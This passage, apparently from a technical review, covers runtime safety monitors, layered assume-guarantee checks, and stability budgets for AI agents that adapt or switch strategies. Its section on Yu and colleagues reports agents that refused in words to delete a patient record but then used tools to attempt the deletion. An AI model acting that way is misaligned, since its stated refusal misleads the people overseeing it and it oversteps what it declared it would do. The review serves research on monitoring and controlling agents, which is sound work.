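The lane information clearly reduced unnecessary stops in this scenario. When the obstacle was ahead, both protected cars stopped and the run ended, so the tests don't cover the return to normal driving. Bansal and colleagues tested the request for a new plan separately, in a simulator whose planner could accept constraints. The car completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle in its lane, in cases where the planner reacted early enough.

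The safety proof assumes static obstacles, working sensors and brakes, and a lane detector that is independent of the faulty obstacle detector, meaning that neither uses the other's output. The trusted program may not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, because one fault could affect both. But in the experiment, a single neural network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Glare could corrupt both outputs at once, even though neither depends on the other.

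If lane detection and obstacle detection are both wrong, Synergistic Simplex can lose much of its protection. In an invented example, a lane error causes an unsafe plan with probability 0.1, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9, and a lane error misleads the trusted program with probability 0.5. By the paper's formulas, the probability of an unsafe result is 0.10 with Perception Simplex, about 0.51 with Synergistic Simplex and 0.91 with no protection. The added risk therefore need not be marginal, although Bansal and colleagues call it that and place such double faults outside the guarantee of either design. The lane markings also come from the untrusted side and can enlarge the set of permitted actions, so a new neural network would need fresh evidence that its lane detection is reliable.

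### Three layers for language-model agents

A car's monitor can check most of what matters just before each command, but some of the information that determines whether an agent's plan is safe arrives much later than the plan. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a separate layer for each stage. Their example is a care robot that has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00 and bring water where needed.

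- The user layer checks the plan before the robot has observed anything. It rejects a visit during rest hours, for instance, and its fallback is to ask for clarification or refuse.
- The operational layer checks whether the current conditions are ones for which the robot has approval. It blocks the visit to room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. Its fallback is to restrict the plan, call a human or bring the robot to a minimal risk condition.
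- The functional layer checks the movements themselves, for example with a barrier function that limits the force of the arm. Its fallback is a corrective action or a safe stop.

Each layer has a contract stating what it assumes and what it guarantees, with a certain probability, if that assumption holds. Each layer's guarantee supplies the assumption of the next. If a layer can't continue, it reports upwards so that the agent can make a new plan. The robot then doesn't have to stay where it stopped when rearranged furniture blocks its way in room 18.

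Bensalem and colleagues give an example with hypothetical success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers. If we don't know how the layers' failures overlap, the probability that the system is safe is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. If each layer works better on plans that the earlier ones have approved, the probabilities might be 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, which multiply to 0.857. Even then, about 14% of tasks would be unsafe, so each layer has to be very reliable for the combination to be acceptable.

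These probabilities also depend on the agent's model, so Bensalem and colleagues say that engineers must estimate them again after replacing the model. The bound from Wan and colleagues covers every possible agent, but a worst case is much harder to measure than an average over one model's usual plans.

The claim that three layers are required is partly a matter of definition. The paper makes a good case that a robot can't check its surroundings before it has observed them, or its movements before it moves. But a single program could run checks at all three stages. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program would be a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries. They argue more convincingly that explicit boundaries have a practical benefit, because an auditor can test each stage separately and find out which one failed.

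In a research agenda that reports no new experiments, Zheng and colleagues propose that the monitor use evidence from the whole development process. Foundation models help build an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and uncertainties. Testing then shows where the system tends to fail, and verification supplies the conditions that the monitor checks. They warn that a threshold found by testing is not a formal guarantee, and that some verified properties can't be monitored because they depend on hidden facts or future events.

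The step from camera images to that description remains the weakest point. A monitor that checks distances to listed objects can't protect a pedestrian the vision system missed. Zheng and colleagues therefore want learned components to report "unknown" when their input is missing, contradictory or too uncertain, so that the monitor can restrict the system or switch to the fallback. This helps when the vision system detects that it is uncertain, but not when it wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence.

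## Stability when agents adjust the loops they act in

A system is safe if it never enters the failure set, and stable if it returns to its target after a disturbance. A gate can keep a system safe without letting it settle, for instance if control keeps passing back and forth between an agent and its fallback. Similarly, a robot that swings back and forth in front of a wall forever is safe but unstable. Stability does not guarantee safety either, since a robot that always ends up at its target may first overshoot into a wall.

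Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity *V* that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that shrinks at every step. Suppose a heater halves the error *x* in a room's temperature every minute. Then *V* = *x*² falls to a quarter of its value each minute, so the error shrinks toward zero from any starting temperature. A barrier function, by contrast, only has to stay at or above zero to give forward invariance.

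### Reacting to old information

Suppose an agent adjusts the number of servers a company rents, and *x* is the surplus in hundreds. At each step the agent corrects by 1.2 times the surplus, which is slightly too much:

*x*(*k*+1) = *x*(*k*) − 1.2*x*(*k*)

Each step leaves a fifth of the error with the opposite sign, so the error soon disappears. Now suppose that each correction relies on a measurement that is one step old:

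*x*(*k*+1) = *x*(*k*) − 1.2*x*(*k*−1)

The table starts with a surplus of 1 that has already lasted one step.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current measurement | 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Measurement one step old | 1 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 | −1.01 | −2.55 |

At step 1 the surplus is gone, but the agent still sees the old surplus and cancels more servers. The swings then grow by about 10% per step. With this delay, the system settles only if each correction is smaller than the measured error. With a delay of ten steps, each correction must stay below about 15% of the measured error.

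For an agent, the delay includes the time its model spends reasoning and the time it waits for tools. Du and Chan analyse this delay with the mathematics used for network delays, and treat a failed model call like a lost message that leaves the previous setting in force. An agent can avoid the growing swings by waiting for each correction to take effect before measuring again, but it then responds more slowly to new disturbances.

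### Switching between stable rules

An agent can also destabilise a system by alternating between two rules that are each stable alone. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*). One rule multiplies it by the matrix [[0,2],[0,0]], which gives (2*b*, 0), and the other multiplies it by [[0,0],[2,0]], which gives (0, 2*a*). Applying either rule twice in a row brings the state to zero. But alternating between them takes the state from (0, 1) to (2, 0), then (0, 4), (8, 0) and (0, 16), growing fourfold every two steps.

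The agent could prevent this by keeping each rule for at least two steps. Control theorists call this minimum wait a dwell time. If *V* halves every second under each rule, and a switch can at most double it, the system settles as long as the agent waits more than a second between switches. *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025) also gives a looser condition, the average dwell time, which allows short bursts of switching if longer pauses make up for them.

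Some installations already limit how often an agent may act. In *Narrow and Deep* (2026), a language-model agent changes the set points, or target values, of a plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. A fixed program checks each change against absolute limits, a maximum step size, hourly and cumulative limits, and a minimum waiting time. It also checks whether a person has recently changed a setting. These rules limit how much the agent can disturb the plant, but a waiting time guarantees stability only if engineers have derived it from the plant's dynamics.

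### Eslami and Yu's five levels of agency

An agent may adapt, switch strategies and cause delays all at once. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) analyse these effects together. They define agency as the authority to change parts of the controller while it is running. A thermostat with a fixed rule is autonomous but has no agency by this definition.

The model combines everything that changes in the loop into one state: the physical system, the agent's memory, the controller's parameters, the active strategy, the workflow and the goal. Tool results and messages from people enter as further signals. The analysis adds up the delays from all these sources.

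| Level | What the agent can change | Design limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | ordinary stability of the fixed controller |
| 2 | its memory and the controller's parameters | *L*ρ < γ |
| 3 | which strategy or tool it uses, from a given list | average time between switches above ln ν / (γ − *L*ρ), or above ln ν / (γ − βτ) with delay |
| 4 | how the components connect, for instance by adding a planner | average time between changes above ln ν′ / γ |
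| 5 | the goal and the design of the controller | all costs together below γ |

Here γ is the rate at which *V* shrinks while the agent changes nothing. The speed of adaptation is at most ρ, and *L* measures how strongly adaptation affects *V*. The total delay is at most τ, and β measures its effect. *V* can jump by at most a factor of ν when the agent switches strategy and ν′ when it changes the workflow.

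At level 5, the limits combine into what Eslami and Yu call a stability budget:

γ > *L*ρ + *L*′η + βτ + (ln ν)/*T* + (ln ν′)/*T*′

The term *L*′η is the amount of the budget used by changing goals at a speed of up to η. *T* is the average time between switches, and *T*′ is the average time between workflow changes. An agent that uses more of the budget for one activity has less for the others.

In the numerical example, γ is 0.609 per second, *L* is 0.8, β is 2.5 and ν is 2.2. Without adaptation or delay, the agent must wait an average of 1.30 seconds between switches. Adapting at a speed of 0.15 raises this to 1.61 seconds. A delay of 0.1 seconds, without adaptation, raises it to 2.20 seconds. A delay of 0.25 seconds, which a single call to a language model can exceed, leaves no stability margin, so the theorem gives no guarantee however rarely the agent switches.

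Eslami and Yu enforce the waiting time between switches with two thresholds, as a thermostat does. The agent switches to one strategy when a score rises to +*h* and to the other when it falls to −*h*. If the score changes by at most *M* per second, it takes at least 2*h*/*M* seconds to get from one threshold to the other. With *h* = 0.5 and *M* = 0.5 per second, switches are at least two seconds apart.

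### What they simulated and what they only proved

The simulations use small systems of equations, mostly with two state variables, and no language model. In one run, the simulated agent adapted slowly, switched every 4 seconds and had a delay of 0.03 seconds. This was within the budget by 0.217, and the state settled. In another, the agent adapted quickly, switched every 0.4 seconds and had a delay of 0.2 seconds. This exceeded the budget by 4.66, and the state grew without limit. A separate simulation showed that switching frequently between two controller designs can destabilise a system that either design would stabilise on its own. Eslami and Yu did not simulate an agent that rewrites its goals, so only the proof supports that part of the budget.

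They conclude that the budget reliably predicts instability. Two runs, one far within the budget and one far over it, are too few to support this. The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition for stability, so a system that exceeds the budget may still be stable.

Another problem is that the theorem does not cover the run in which the state settled. Eslami and Yu take γ from the matrix of the slower strategy, but their simulated system also contains a delayed term, which still acts when the delay is close to zero. Adding this term to the matrix lowers the slowest decay rate from 0.61 to about 0.10 per second. *V* grows with the square of the state, so it can shrink at no more than about 0.20 per second. The adaptation and switching terms total 0.32 in that run, which is more than this decay can offset. In the printed equations, the adapting parameter also has no effect on the state.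 The simulations illustrate how switching and delay can destabilise a system, but they do not validate the formula.

The proof for level 5 assumes that someone has found a suitable Lyapunov function for every configuration the agent might choose. Finding these functions is feasible if the agent chooses from ten tested controllers, but much harder if it invents new ones. Under the theorem, the goals also settle to fixed values, so it does not describe an agent that keeps receiving new tasks.

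### Loops and drift in tool-using agents

An agent that works with files and web pages has no obvious equivalent of a temperature error. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) defines stability to mean that expected progress towards the goal never decreases. Real work does not always meet this definition. For example, a coding agent that replaces an old module may break forty tests before it repairs them, so the number of failing tests rises even though the work is going well.

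Some failures are visible without a measure of progress. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on four tasks. Each model could read files, write files and run Python code for up to ten turns. One task was a legitimate request to calculate an average profit, and another was a request to delete a patient's record "just for fun". The other two were dilemmas, such as moving a patient up a waiting list to save a child, where the researchers expected the models to refuse.

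An agent counted as being in a loop if it made the same tool call at least three times in a row. The table shows results for agents that started work without first reflecting on the ethics of the request.

| Model | Deletion: refused in words | Deletion: used tools | Loops in the two dilemmas | Loop in the deletion task | Loop in the legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | no | 0 | no | no |
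| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | yes | 1 | no | no |
| GPT-4o | yes | yes | 2 | yes | no |
| Llama-3 | yes | no | 0 | no | no |
| Llama-3.1 | yes | yes | 1 | yes | yes |
| Qwen-2.5 | yes | yes | 1 | yes | no |
| Mistral-7B | no | no | 0 | no | no |

Four of the seven models refused to delete the record but used tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the request unethical, read the database several times and then tried to run code that would remove the record. Yu and colleagues call this safety drift. In the legitimate task, one agent calculated the correct average early on and then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns. Yu and colleagues call such loops operational hallucination, because the agent keeps acting as if the task were unfinished.

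These are measurements of real agents, but each model attempted each task only once under these conditions. The drift measure compares an agent's words with its actions over a whole run, so it does not show how the agent's behaviour changed from turn to turn. It also counts merely reading the file as a violation. The results show that a verbal refusal is weak evidence of safe behaviour, but they do not establish how often current agents drift.

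Yu and colleagues propose a supervision layer that compares each tool call with the agent's earlier refusals, tracks whether the task is progressing and can stop the run. When they replayed the recorded cases of drift, the layer's checks flagged every unsafe call before anything changed. But the checks reused the logic that had scored the runs, so they were likely to succeed. A live system would also have to tell loops from useful repetition. For example, an agent waiting for a program to finish may repeatedly send the same status request, and only the replies show whether anything has changed.

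*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) measures drift more directly in loops where each output becomes the next input. It converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares it with the previous text and with the first one. It uses these comparisons to classify a loop as contracting, oscillating or exploring. The classification depends only on how similar the texts are, so a contracting loop can be settling on a wrong answer.

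### Set points, priorities and limits in CASE

The CASE framework by Telukunta and colleagues uses control-theory terms to describe agents in companies. The user's intent is the set point, and evaluations of the agent's work are the sensors. One of these evaluations measures how far the current plan has moved from the intent. If a safety metric fails to improve within a fixed number of attempts, a fallback policy or a person takes over. The gateway that handles tool calls enforces limits on time and spending, so the agent can't bypass them by persuasion.

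Windup is a problem in controllers that add up past errors. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a temperature target that cannot be reached because the cooling is already at its maximum. The total error keeps growing, and the controller overshoots once conditions change. Telukunta and colleagues liken this to the failed attempts that accumulate in an agent's context and lead to more retries, and they recommend trimming these records. But an agent that loses all record of a failed attempt may repeat it.

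CASE also adjusts how much an agent may do without approval. If the target is 99% acceptable decisions, the agent may make 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and it loses autonomy as it uses up this allowance. This is also a feedback loop, so delay matters. If people discover errors a month late, the agent keeps its autonomy during a month with many errors and loses it after the problem has gone.

To support the framework, Telukunta and colleagues classified 62 published incidents. They assigned 52 mainly to the control of a single agent and 7 to interactions between agents. Language models did the initial coding, and the first author settled disagreements. The study shows where failures occurred, but it does not compare agents with and without the proposed controls. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that their equations state conditions for governance and do not derive results.

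### Several agents in one loop

Suppose two agents manage the same pool of servers, and each corrects by 1.2 times any surplus or shortage. Either agent alone would bring the pool close to the right size. Together they correct by 2.4 times the error, which turns a surplus of 1 into a shortage of 1.4, then a surplus of 1.96, then a shortage of 2.74. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) warns that actions can amplify each other in this way even when each has passed its own check. It therefore requires agents to negotiate over shared resources, and a separate authority to approve what they agree on.

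Eslami and Yu note that no single agent can check the stability budget if different agents control the adaptation, delays and switching. They suggest giving the agents a shared budget or a common supervisor, but leave the method to future work.

Process engineers often avoid negotiation by fixing priorities in advance. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) describes a cow barn in which a single fan controls both air quality and temperature. Carbon dioxide must stay below 1,000 parts per million, and the temperature should stay above 5 °C. On a cold day, one controller might output a fan speed of 60% to maintain air quality while another outputs 20% to keep the barn warm. A selector chooses the higher speed because air quality has priority, so the temperature may fall below 5 °C.

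The same principle works when language models act as the operators. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes Nogueira and Skogestad's system, in which each control loop has its own agent and a fixed selector decides which agent has priority in every conflict, whatever the models write. They demonstrated it on a single ventilation system. Even with the selector, the agents can destabilise the system if they react too strongly or too late.

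CASE limits chains of failures between agents by requiring *k*, the average number of further failures that each failure triggers, to stay below 1 under the worst load. At *k* = 0.8, one failure leads to an average of five in total, including itself, while at *k* = 1.2, each generation of failures is on average 20% larger than the last. Telukunta and colleagues report no measured value of *k* for a working fleet.

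### No validated model of the agent

A stability proof needs a model of everything in the loop. Engineers can measure how fast a barn cools, but nobody has a validated equation that predicts a language-model agent's next action from its state. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) studies content that keeps influencing an agent and proposes a possible Lyapunov function for this effect. It does not claim that the agent converges, because a deployed model's true state and the rule by which it changes are inaccessible. *RAudit* (2026) steers a model's reasoning with a PID controller, a standard industrial design that responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. It also describes this treatment as an approximation.

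Du and Chan treat an agent's mistakes as disturbances to a stable system, to try to avoid modelling the agent itself. If a controller halves the error at each step and the agent's mistakes add at most 0.1, the error eventually stays within about 0.2. This property is called input-to-state stability. The difficulty is justifying the 0.1 bound. If a model only chooses a set point between 18 and 22 degrees, the permitted range limits its mistakes, but an agent with command-line access has no comparable limit. Du and Chan call their result a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

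Some limits work without a mathematical model of the agent. If a program allows at most 20 tool calls and each call has a time limit, every loop will end, whichever AI model is running. The agent may not have finished its task by then.
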